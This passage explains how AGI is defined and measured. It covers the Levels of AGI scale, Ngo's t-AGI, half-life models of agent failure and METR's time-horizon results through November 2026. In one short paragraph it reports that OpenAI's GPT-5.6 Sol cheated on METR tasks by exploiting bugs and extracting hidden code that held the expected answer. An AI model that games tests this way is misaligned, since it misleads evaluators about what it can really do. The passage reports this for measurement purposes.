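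One reply is that Expert is a grade of performance, not the entry point to AGI. A general system enters the scale at Emerging, where it only has to equal an unskilled human, and it can be just as general without ever reaching Expert. This answers the objection for Expert but only partly for Competent, the level that Morris and colleagues identify with the usual meaning of AGI. Many people perform at or above the median on most everyday tasks, such as writing a letter, planning a trip and checking a bill. But if the tasks are professional ones like those in the table above, nobody alive matches the median practitioner at most of them. Whether a human could reach Competent therefore depends on which tasks are on the list, and no such list exists.

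A strict rule is hard for people to meet even when it covers only everyday faculties. Burnell and colleagues describe, among other profiles, a system that beats the median person on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only about 1 person in 1,000 would do the same. They are related, so the true share is higher, but an ordinary person would still fail.

Morris, Altman and colleagues accept that people are uneven, so they use groups of people as the baseline. The Expert level compares a system with something like a large firm, where a different specialist handles each task. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* gives a good reason for this comparison. Employers hire people who specialize in the job, so skilled adults are the right baseline for predicting effects on work. The comparison is less suited to judging general intelligence. Passing at the Expert level on a highly varied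 list of tasks, including learning, would be strong evidence of generality, but failing would be weak evidence against it, since every human fails too.

### Degrees of generality

The scale has five grades of performance above zero but only two categories of breadth, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, call it a valuable starting point but argue that generality comes in degrees. A self-driving car and a Go program both count as narrow, even though the car has to plan a route, avoid obstacles and obey traffic law and the Go program only plays Go.

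One proposal has five levels of generality above a null level, G.0. A G.1 system, such as AlphaGo, masters one task and can't transfer its ability even to closely related ones. A G.2 system masters a set of related tasks, such as the driving tasks of a Waymo robotaxi. A G.3 system covers several domains that call on different abilities, such as language, logic and creative work. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are both at this level. A G.4 system can operate successfully in most human cognitive domains, and a G.5 system can do every human cognitive task.

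The criticism is fair to the table but less so to the definition behind it, since Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given standard, and that range can be wide or narrow. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's five levels also need a list of domains to establish what counts as "the majority of human cognitive domains", just as "most tasks" needs a list of tasks. Because they attach no percentiles to words like "successfully", their levels indicate little about skill. ChatGPT-3.5 and the much more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet get the same grade and differ only in their separate ratings for autonomy, impact on the environment and complexity of goals.

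### Ratings of recent models

Raters have applied the scale to newer models by judgment rather than by measuring the percentiles it requires. In a 2025 note, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, listed ChatGPT and Gemini as Emerging AGI under the framework. In early 2026, Todd cited the 2025 revision of the scale as evidence that Competent AGI had not arrived. The revision is weaker evidence than its date suggests, because its discussion of current systems still describes the models of September 2023.

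Todd's own assessment is more useful. Todd considers models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 superhuman at reading and recalling text and expert at coding tasks that take several hours, but weaker than nearly everyone at running projects that last longer than about two days, navigating visually, dealing with people trying to scam them, and learning from experience over more than about a week. This profile matches Peak's, and Todd concludes that such models are remarkably general but not yet AGI. A judge who accepted a bare majority of tasks as enough might have decided otherwise. The assessment dates from early 2026, before GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't cover the latest models.

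In September 2026, Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* rated GPT-6 Astra "competent AGI". Forrester, a research firm, used its own scale, which has four stages and no percentiles. Its competent stage requires a system to work effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision". A system that could do only that would be narrow on the Google DeepMind scale.

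## Ngo's definition by length of expert work

Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, built his 2023 definition around the length of tasks, which the Levels of AGI scale doesn't specify. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, he calls a system a t-AGI if it outperforms most human experts at most cognitive tasks when each expert has time t to do the task. If a system beats most accountants, lawyers and programmers at what they can do in an hour, but not at what they can do in a day, it is a 1-hour AGI. His examples run from one second to one year.

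| Time given to the expert | Examples of tasks |
|---|---|
| 1 second | answering trivia questions, recognizing objects in pictures, judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
| 1 minute | answering questions about a short text or video, looking up facts, justifying an opinion |
| 1 hour | sitting exams, diagnosing patients, giving legal opinions, writing short articles |
| 1 day | negotiating business deals, developing apps, reviewing scientific papers |
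| 1 month | founding a startup, supervising large projects, becoming proficient in a new field |
| 1 year | almost everything |

The time limit applies only to the human. The AI can run for any length of time and in any number of copies, because Ngo expects that a system that can do a task will almost always need only a tiny share of the world's computing power to do it. He compares systems with experts because most people have little practice at most tasks, so beating "most humans" at chess, for example, would mean very little.

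Like the Levels of AGI scale, the definition does not include a list of tasks. A commenter on Ngo's post asked how to classify a system that performs at the one-second level on some tasks and the one-day level on others. If "most" means a bare majority, the system is rated at the longest t for which it wins on more than half of the tasks, however badly it does on the rest.

Ngo extends the definition to groups. A (t,n)-AGI beats any group of n humans who work together for time t, and he thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI. Another commenter objected that 8 billion people couldn't work together on one task for a year, so nobody could measure the performance the system has to beat.

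### The 2023 predictions

Ngo thought the systems of 2023 were 1-second AGIs, close to being 1-minute AGIs, and a couple of years away from being 1-hour AGIs. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2025), cites METR's estimate that the best model of March 2025 had a 50% chance of finishing a task that takes a human 59 minutes. This fits Ngo's forecast only loosely, because METR's tasks covered software, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning, and finishing half of them is easier than beating most experts at most kinds of hour-long work.

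Ngo also listed things that he thought AI would more likely than not do by the end of 2025. He was roughly right that it would build simple apps on its own. He was too optimistic in predicting that it would beat any human at any computer task that takes an office worker ten minutes, since even in early 2026 Todd rated the best models worse than almost all humans at navigating visually. Todd's assessment supports Ngo's prediction that the best humans would still be better at pursuing a plan over several days. Ngo also expected the best humans to stay ahead at finding new theorems. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of forecasts, marks as false a more optimistic prediction that an OpenAI model would in 2025 solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. Ngo's predictions ended with 2025, so the advances of 2026 don't count against them. Some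 of Ngo's other predictions, such as "award-winning short stories", are too vague to score.

In the comments, Ngo guessed that t would grow tenfold every year and a half, which put coherent work over several days six or seven years away. That rate is hard to reconcile with his "couple of years" to a 1-hour AGI, because going from a second to an hour would take more than five years, and going from a minute to an hour would take nearly three. METR's doubling time of seven months means tenfold growth in just under two years, which is close to his guess. Another commenter expected growth to speed up once AI started to automate AI research.

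### Chained steps and error correction

Ngo orders tasks by length mainly because he thinks that staying coherent over time is very difficult, even for people. He adds that long tasks take a model further from the situations it was trained on. Long tasks are also harder for a purely mathematical reason.

Suppose a task has n independent steps, a system gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake makes the whole task fail. The system then succeeds with probability pⁿ. If p = 0.99 and n = 100, that probability is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, so a system that gets each step right 99% of the time fails at almost two out of three such tasks.

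Solving the formula for length gives H = ln s / ln p, the number of steps in the longest task that the system completes with probability s. At a 50% success rate, H is 69 steps for p = 0.99 and 693 for p = 0.999. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% looks negligible on a benchmark of single steps, but it allows the system to complete tasks ten times as long.

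A system that checks its work can do much better. If it repairs a share r of its errors, each step leaves an uncorrected error with probability (1 − p)(1 − r), and the whole task succeeds with probability [1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)]ⁿ. With p = 0.99 and r = 0.9, each step fails with probability 0.001, and the system completes 100 steps about 90% of the time. Repairing nine errors in ten therefore has the same effect as making a tenth as many. But repairs take extra steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into 80. This is a good reason to measure length by the expert's time instead of the system's steps.

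Some errors are also much harder to repair than others. The same paper describes an agent that took 98 actions in 22 minutes. Only two changed anything outside the run, one renaming an account and the other sending a message to the wrong person. An agent can change an account name back, but it may not be able to recall a message before someone reads it. A high average r is therefore not very reassuring if the few unrepaired errors are irreversible.

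*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) classifies successful runs on 36 tasks that agents did by typing commands to a computer. In 39% to 44% of these runs, depending on the agent's training, the agent made an error, then found and fixed it. This share isn't r, because it leaves out the runs that failed. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, gives a more pessimistic account. It describes a "no-recovery bottleneck", in which an agent that has accepted a wrong result deep into a task usually can't detect it and go back. Feedback may explain the difference, because a computer often prints an error message when a command fails, but a wrong figure in a report looks like any other figure. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR found that newer models adapted to mistakes much better than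 an early GPT-4 model but still struggled where feedback was unclear.

### Ord's half-life model

Ord applied the same reasoning to time. In his model, an AI agent has a constant risk of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task, just as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. Success then falls exponentially with task length. If T₅₀ is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, its chance of completing a task of length t is

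S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀).

T₅₀ is the agent's half-life. The length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, T₈₀, follows from setting S(t) to 0.8 and taking logarithms:

T₈₀ / T₅₀ = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32.

As a check, an agent with an 80% chance of completing each of three stretches of work has a 0.8³ = 0.512 chance of completing all three, so T₅₀ is about three times T₈₀. (METR's measured 80% horizons are shorter than this implies, at a quarter to a sixth of its 50% horizons.) By the same calculation, T₉₉ is about 1/69 of T₅₀, so an agent with a half-life of eight hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to seven minutes.

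Under the model, an agent that can do a day's work can't necessarily do two days' work, because doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord found that the model fit METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, which has an extra parameter. He took this as a sign that long tasks are made of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

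Humans did better on long tasks than they would have with a constant risk of failure per unit of time. On METR's tasks, they succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours and more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. A half-life of 1.5 hours would leave about 0.4% at 12 hours. (Ord gives 6.25%, but that figure comes from halving the success rate at each doubling of length instead of squaring it.) Humans may have done better because they are better at correcting mistakes, or the data may mix people of different ability.

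Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) dropped the assumption that the risk of failure is constant. Another researcher had fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ), where s sets the timescale. The risk is constant if k = 1 and falls during a task if k is below 1. AI models had a k of about 0.6 and humans about 0.37. The choice of curve greatly changes the estimated horizon at high reliability. With k = 0.6, an agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 25 seconds, compared with seven minutes under constant risk. METR's curve gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long as the new curve does, and Ord calls such horizons "deeply uncertain".

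However, the risk may only appear to fall because the tasks vary in difficulty. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve, a possibility Ord raised in a footnote in 2025. Suppose half of all tasks have a 1% risk of failure per step and the other half have a 10% risk. An agent would complete 63% of ten-step tasks and 47% of twenty-step tasks, although a constant risk across all tasks would predict only 39% for the longer ones. The risk would seem to fall during a task even though it stays constant within each one. Zhao proves that curves like those fitted to METR's data, however accurate, can't rule out a risk that rises during a task. Repeated attempts at the same task are more informative, and Zhao's analysis of METR's repeated runs found no evidence of falling risk.

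### Experiments on long runs

Researchers can study the risk more directly by designing a task whose steps they can check. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then showed them one word per turn and asked for a running total. The models had the facts and the plan, so they could fail only in carrying out the plan. Almost all of them got the first step right nearly every time. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

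The accuracy of individual turns also fell over time. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain more or fewer mistakes. The models did worse at turn 100 when the history contained more mistakes, so errors made further errors more likely, which violates the independence assumption behind pⁿ. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't have this problem. In a separate test with all the words in a single turn, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, while the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, managed 432. Adding numbers is a very limited kind of work, but the result shows that one weakness of long runs can shrink quickly.

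Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine mostly older or small models and found that a pⁿ curve fit best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of a long run to 44% in the last third, so p wasn't constant. In a task where agents had to follow a hidden chain of links by calling a tool at each link, Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time with 8 links. If p were constant, it would have succeeded about 76% of the time with 16 links, but it succeeded only 13% of the time. The models are too old to indicate what current agents can do, but this result shows that success on short tasks can be a poor guide to success on longer ones.

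Zhao's experiments are more informative about length itself because they put the same steps into tasks of different lengths. Each step multiplied the previous result by one number and added another. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task had 24 steps, but in only 573 of 800 when it had 48. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed an even larger drop when its task grew from 48 steps to 96. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the effect in the first model and about half in the second. In these experiments, p depended on n, but these were small models doing arithmetic, so the size of the effect may not carry over to office work. *Beyond the Leaderboard* cites a similar result for agents that browse the web. Their success rate fell from 40–50% to below 10% when the same task was part of a longer history, mainly because they lost track of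 the goal and got stuck in loops.

### Can long projects be divided?

Ngo's scale ends at one year because he thinks longer projects, such as proving Fermat's Last Theorem, can almost always be divided into subtasks that "don't require full global context", though he grants that the context often helps. If he is right, a 1-year AGI could complete a ten-year project as a series of shorter ones.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) shows how well dividing a long task into small steps can work. The task was the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. The researchers used a fresh call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for each move, and gave it only the strategy, the current position and the previous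 move. They repeated each call until one answer had come up three more times than any other. The system completed the puzzle without an error.

Voting is very effective when errors are independent. If each call is right with probability p and the winner needs a lead of k votes, the right answer wins with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ), even if all the wrong votes go to the same answer. If one call in a thousand is wrong, a system making a million moves without voting would almost certainly make a mistake. With k = 3, voting picks a wrong answer only about once in a billion moves, so the system has about a 99.9% chance of completing the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues also threw out overlong and badly formatted answers, which reduced the errors that calls shared.

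But the researchers supplied both the strategy and the division into moves. In research, finding these is often the hardest part. Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had a gap, which he repaired with the help of an approach he had abandoned years earlier. If a different mathematician had done each year's work and passed on only the finished results, the last one might not have known about the abandoned approach.

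A fresh start works well if a short, verified summary contains everything that matters, as the position of the disks does in the puzzle. A lawsuit or a new company is much harder to summarize. When Zhao restarted the 48-step task at step 25 with the correct intermediate result, the error rate went back to that of a short task. But when Mittal shortened the history that models could see, their success fell faster with task length, apparently because they lost their own earlier reasoning. *On Economics of A(S)I Agents*, a forum post, argues that a relay of agents is worse than a single agent retrying, because if risk falls during a task, each new agent starts again where the risk is highest. This argument depends on risk falling during a task, and Zhao's work weakens the evidence for that.

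Learning is the hardest kind of work to divide. A commenter pointed out that becoming a surgeon or learning higher mathematics from scratch takes more than a year. Ten trainees who each study surgery for a year can't together replace one surgeon. This limit matters little for existing professions if an AI has already acquired the knowledge in training. But a 1-year AGI might be unable to enter a new profession that takes people five years to master, so "almost everything" is too strong.

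### Tasks of equal length

Of two tasks that take an expert equally long, one can be much harder for an AI than the other. In the comments, Steven Byrnes compared summarizing a 10,000-page book with researching a new kind of lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light), each of which takes a person about a month. He expected AI to manage the summary soon, if it couldn't already, but thought the research was "forever beyond LLMs" without new algorithms. When he had done such research himself, he spent a month or two building up concepts specific to the device, for which the internet had no close equivalent, and could then immediately list the effects of, say, using a weaker laser.

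Ngo agreed that AI wouldn't master all month-long tasks at once, but expected it to master them closer together in time than people would otherwise think. He also questioned the example of summarizing a book. He thought AI could soon write a passable summary, since a little more skill makes a summary a little better, but would take much longer to beat what a typical expert could write in a month, because the expert would explore the book's ideas and how they connect. This is a good reply, since a t-AGI has to beat the expert. But it only narrows the gap between the two tasks, because the lidar researcher has to find out things that nobody has written down, while everything the summarizer needs is in the book.

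Byrnes also asked how to count an expert's preparation. The physicist Edward Witten could answer some questions about string theory in one second, but only because of years of thought. Ngo replied that he would count the research itself as the long task. He considered it unfair to test an AI on the specific questions that one expert had been studying.

Experiments support Byrnes on the main point. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, with partial credit for unfinished work. The average score in software fell from 0.90 on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 0.44 on tasks that take at least two hours. In document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A single t for both kinds of work would depend heavily on how many tasks of each kind the tester included.

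## METR's time horizon measurements

METR also measures the length of a task by how long an expert takes, but it tests AI agents almost entirely on software tasks, which avoids mixing very different kinds of work. An agent's time horizon is the length of task that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. If an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours, METR predicts that it will succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. The horizon doesn't measure how long the agent can work unattended, because the agent usually finishes several times faster than the expert.

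METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), an earlier version of its paper on long software tasks. Its chart of time horizons against model release dates has become unusually influential for a benchmark result. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, credit the chart with helping to start the campaign for a slowdown in AI development.

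### How METR computes a horizon

METR first collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each task is self-contained and has a clear success criterion that a computer can check. It must also be hard to split into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour math problems would count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier fixes. Such a task is a sequence of dependent steps, like the three accounting jobs done in a row.

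METR then pays professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the AI. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful completion times and ignores failures, so if three engineers finish in one, two and four hours and a fourth fails, the task counts as a two-hour task. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR typically had about four attempts per task. For 29% of the tasks, it had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate instead.

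These experts are new to each project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. METR expects that someone who already knew the code would often need less time. An accountant who has handled a client's affairs for ten years would set a much higher standard than the people METR hires.

Next, METR runs the agent six times on each task and records every run as a success or a failure. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

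ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time a human takes, in minutes. The number α is higher for more capable agents, and β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Their values are those that best fit the recorded successes and failures, with less weight on each task in a large family of similar tasks so that no one family dominates.

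At the 50% horizon, success and failure are equally likely, so the left side of the equation is zero and T₅₀ = 2^(α/β). At the 80% horizon, success is four times as likely as failure, so the left side is ln 4 ≈ 1.386 and T₈₀ = 2^((α − 1.386)/β).

Suppose the fit gives α = 4.2 and β = 0.6. The 50% horizon is 2⁷ = 128 minutes, or just over two hours. The 80% horizon is 2^(2.814/0.6), or about 26 minutes. The same curve predicts an 86% chance of success on a 15-minute task and a 24% chance on an eight-hour task.

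### What a 50% chance of success means

According to METR, an agent with a 50% success rate on two-hour tasks falls somewhere between having an even chance on every task and always succeeding on the same half. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's first set of tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded in all six runs on about a third, failed in all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With an even chance on every task, it would succeed in all six runs on only about one task in 64.

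Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI models. If runs were independent and the chance of success depended only on the model and the length of the task, a model's runs on a given task would all have had the same result in about 60% of cases. The actual share was 83%. An agent's failures therefore depend heavily on which task it gets, and rerunning it on a task it has failed will often produce another failure. An employer may be able to learn which jobs not to give the agent, which wouldn't be possible if failures were random. But repeated attempts and voting, which can make up for random failures, don't help with a job the agent is unable to do.

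The pattern also helps to explain why METR's 80% horizons are so short. In Ord's half-life model, the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, which would give GPT-5 an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. The forum user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, relays METR's figure of 25 minutes, a ratio of 0.18. Ord's later curve, with falling risk, implies a ratio of 0.15, so GPT-5's ratio is between the two models' and closer to the later one. But GPT-5 always completes some tasks and never completes others, which supports Zhao's alternative explanation, a mixture of easy and hard tasks.

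The gap between the two horizons also depends on how METR fits the curve. In a January 2026 note on the limitations of its method, METR explains that a curve with only two parameters cannot fit the top and bottom separately. If an agent gets better at long tasks that it used to complete 20% of the time, the whole curve can flatten, which lowers the 80% horizon even if the agent performs just as well on short tasks as before. In the example above, if the 50% horizon doubled to 256 minutes while β fell from 0.6 to 0.4, the 80% horizon would fall from 26 minutes to 23.

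METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, which would be closer to the reliability an office expects of an accountant. Estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the estimate.

These horizons don't measure the agent's success rate against the experts' own. By Ord's figures, METR's human testers completed only a little over 20% of the 12-hour tasks, so an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would succeed at them more often than the testers did. That is not quite the same as beating them in Ngo's sense, since some testers may have given up on tasks they could have finished with more time. Still, a 50% success rate on long tasks is not obviously below expert level, whereas the same rate on tax returns would be.

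### Results up to May 2026

METR's first suite had 170 tasks. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the suite to 228 tasks, adding 73, removing 15 and revising 53. The table gives 50% horizons in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The last figure comes from Ajeya Cotra of METR.

| Model | First suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
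| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not measured | about 720 (318–3,960) |

METR calculates the intervals by recomputing each horizon many times, each with a new random selection of task families, tasks and runs. The intervals mostly reflect how much the result depends on which tasks METR chose. METR tested the models in each column on much the same tasks, so their order is more certain than the overlapping intervals suggest.

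The choice of tasks also affects the estimated speed of progress. With the first suite, METR found that horizons had doubled every 165 days since 2023. With the new suite, it found a doubling time of 131 days, because GPT-4's horizon fell by more than half and GPT-5's rose by 55%. For models since 2024, the new suite shortened the estimate from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty, which it calls a natural consequence of updating the suite without rigid selection criteria. Even though METR isn't choosing tasks to favor a model of its own, its choices changed both estimates by about a fifth.

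The longest tasks are the weakest part of the suite. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR measured human times for only five of them, and the rest have estimated times. A horizon of a day or more therefore depends on a small number of tasks and mostly on estimates of their length.

Claude Opus 4.6 reached that range in February 2026. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives its horizon as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, or from two-thirds of an eight-hour working day to more than eight days. Cotra doesn't take the exact number literally, but still finds it a big surprise. In January, when Opus 4.5 led with about five hours, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours. Opus 4.6 reached half that within weeks.

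Horizons this long are also sensitive to small choices in the analysis. In March 2026, METR described a mistake in its fitting procedure. Correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% but affected earlier models less.

On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite, which was close to saturation. In June, METR ran the newer Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's ability. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved, but it occasionally misread subtle instructions.

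Cheating also made the measurement harder. Later that month, METR found that the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how testers detected and treated runs in which the model had exploited bugs or broken the task's rules, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer.

### The update of November 2026

METR published a major update on November 20, 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) test public models on abilities that matter for automating AI research, and they warn in the rest of the title that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*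 (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review.

On the verifiable tasks, progress has continued at about the same exponential rate. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that horizons double about every 3.6 months and that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. These figures fit the earlier ones, since at that rate Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February would become about 46 hours by September. The work-week figure is more than three times the 12 hours that Huxiu reported for GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that the two figures are based on different kinds of work.

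In 2023, Ngo guessed that tasks requiring a week of coherent work were six or seven years away, but software agents reached them in about three. These tasks have a known goal and an automatic score. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for successful attempts, works best on such tasks because a computer can generate the reward. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where the researcher may not find out for a year whether the choice was good.

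### Tasks that require judgment

The November update therefore also tests two kinds of judgment. In one test, models designed new evaluations (tests of AI systems). METR's researchers, who design evaluations for a living, scored the designs and considered none of them useful.

However, Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now graded "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". If so, the bar must be lower than actual usefulness. According to Faisal's article, no model clears the bar on judgment-heavy work, which is hard to reconcile with Opus 5.5's grade unless "borderline" doesn't count as clearing it. By either account, the best models fell well short of an expert whose designs METR would want to use.

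In the other test, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The test probably used Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a dataset of conceptual arguments with ratings, which METR also used earlier in the fall to evaluate Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026) and Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). There is no automatic way to check whether an argument is good, so human opinion has to serve as the standard. That is reasonable while models are clearly worse than people, but it would become a problem if they got better, because a model that correctly spotted a flaw the human raters had missed would lose points.

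These two tests cover a tiny part of what people mean by judgment, and neither has a natural scale like hours of work. Researchers can measure a doubling in a model's time horizon, but not in its taste in evaluations. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, quoted in the same coverage, welcomes the new tests and isn't surprised by the results.

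They are also consistent with METR's other evaluations. On an open-ended research task in June, Mythos 5 made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize. Poor choices like these can keep a week of research from producing anything useful, even if the programming is flawless.

### What the statistical criticism changes

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced log₂ t in the formula with a flexible curve, f(log₂ t), which can rise at varying rates but can never fall. Every AI model shares the same curve, so f describes how human time converts into difficulty for AI in general. A second version also estimates a separate difficulty for each task.

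To test whether the extra flexibility helped, they fitted the curves on four-fifths of the task families and predicted results on the remaining fifth. Both versions did better than the standard straight line on all 12 accuracy measures, although the results for most individual models were too noisy to show a clear difference.

The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so a half-hour task in this suite is barely harder for AI than a two-minute one. Improving from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than improving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. The new curve mainly changes the estimates for six older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of these estimates move outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the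 same.

Nguyen and Fithian say they don't challenge the exponential trend, and their calculation doesn't use release dates. They also estimated each model's ability without converting it into human time. Once rescaled, these estimates matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons did. They suggest that METR may have been measuring general ability on its tasks, using hours as a convenient label.

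The finding also complicates the November update. If difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, it could also barely rise between one day and one week, or it could rise steeply, and the number of hours alone can't distinguish these cases. Nguyen and Fithian had tasks of up to about 30 hours and warn that longer ones may not follow the same pattern.

A second reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), published on November 29, accounts throughout the calculation for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. This widens the confidence intervals on the horizons by 14%. Counting failed human attempts has a larger effect, raising the horizons by 28% to 47%, because METR averages only the times of people who succeeded, who are probably faster than a typical expert. For a model with a 12-hour horizon, the correction would give 15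 to 18 hours. The experts' unfamiliarity with the code biases the horizons upward instead, because they take longer than someone who knows the project would.

ErnestScribbler also considers the possibility that METR's experts were systematically fast or slow. An error as large as the typical difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could actually be about 5 or 28 hours.

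But the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, so are all the horizons, and their doubling time stays the same. The trend would be wrong only if the error grew or shrank with the length of the task. That could happen if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best experts, whose times would be shorter than an ordinary expert's. METR would then be underestimating both the newest models and the speed of progress. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data and has asked METR for it.

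Past growth is therefore fairly well established, but whether it will continue is a separate question. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, posted in February 2026, Jonas Moss fits four reasonable growth curves to the Time Horizon 1.1 data. The curves fit past data about equally well but give very different forecasts. Moss also argues that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. If so, they are less trustworthy than the 50% horizons, even though they matter more for judging whether a system performs tasks "reliably".

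### Why a long horizon is weak evidence of breadth

METR says that a two-hour time horizon does not mean an AI can do all the intellectual work a person can do in two hours, because METR's test tasks come mainly from three technical fields. A system with a work-week horizon in software could still be very bad at planning a wedding or training a new employee.

METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, from very different starting points. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. If they varied by a factor of a thousand, a system that could do 40-hour tasks in its best field could do only 2.4-minute tasks in its worst.

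In some fields, human time may not be the right measure of how difficult a task is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found little correlation between human time and AI success on tasks that involve understanding videos, and that another team found human time a poor predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A horizon in such a field would mean very little, since the AI might fail at many short tasks and succeed at many long ones. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming problems and found it useful for ranking models on them. But the paper treats the resulting horizons as summaries of one benchmark, which depend on the human baseline and the type of task.

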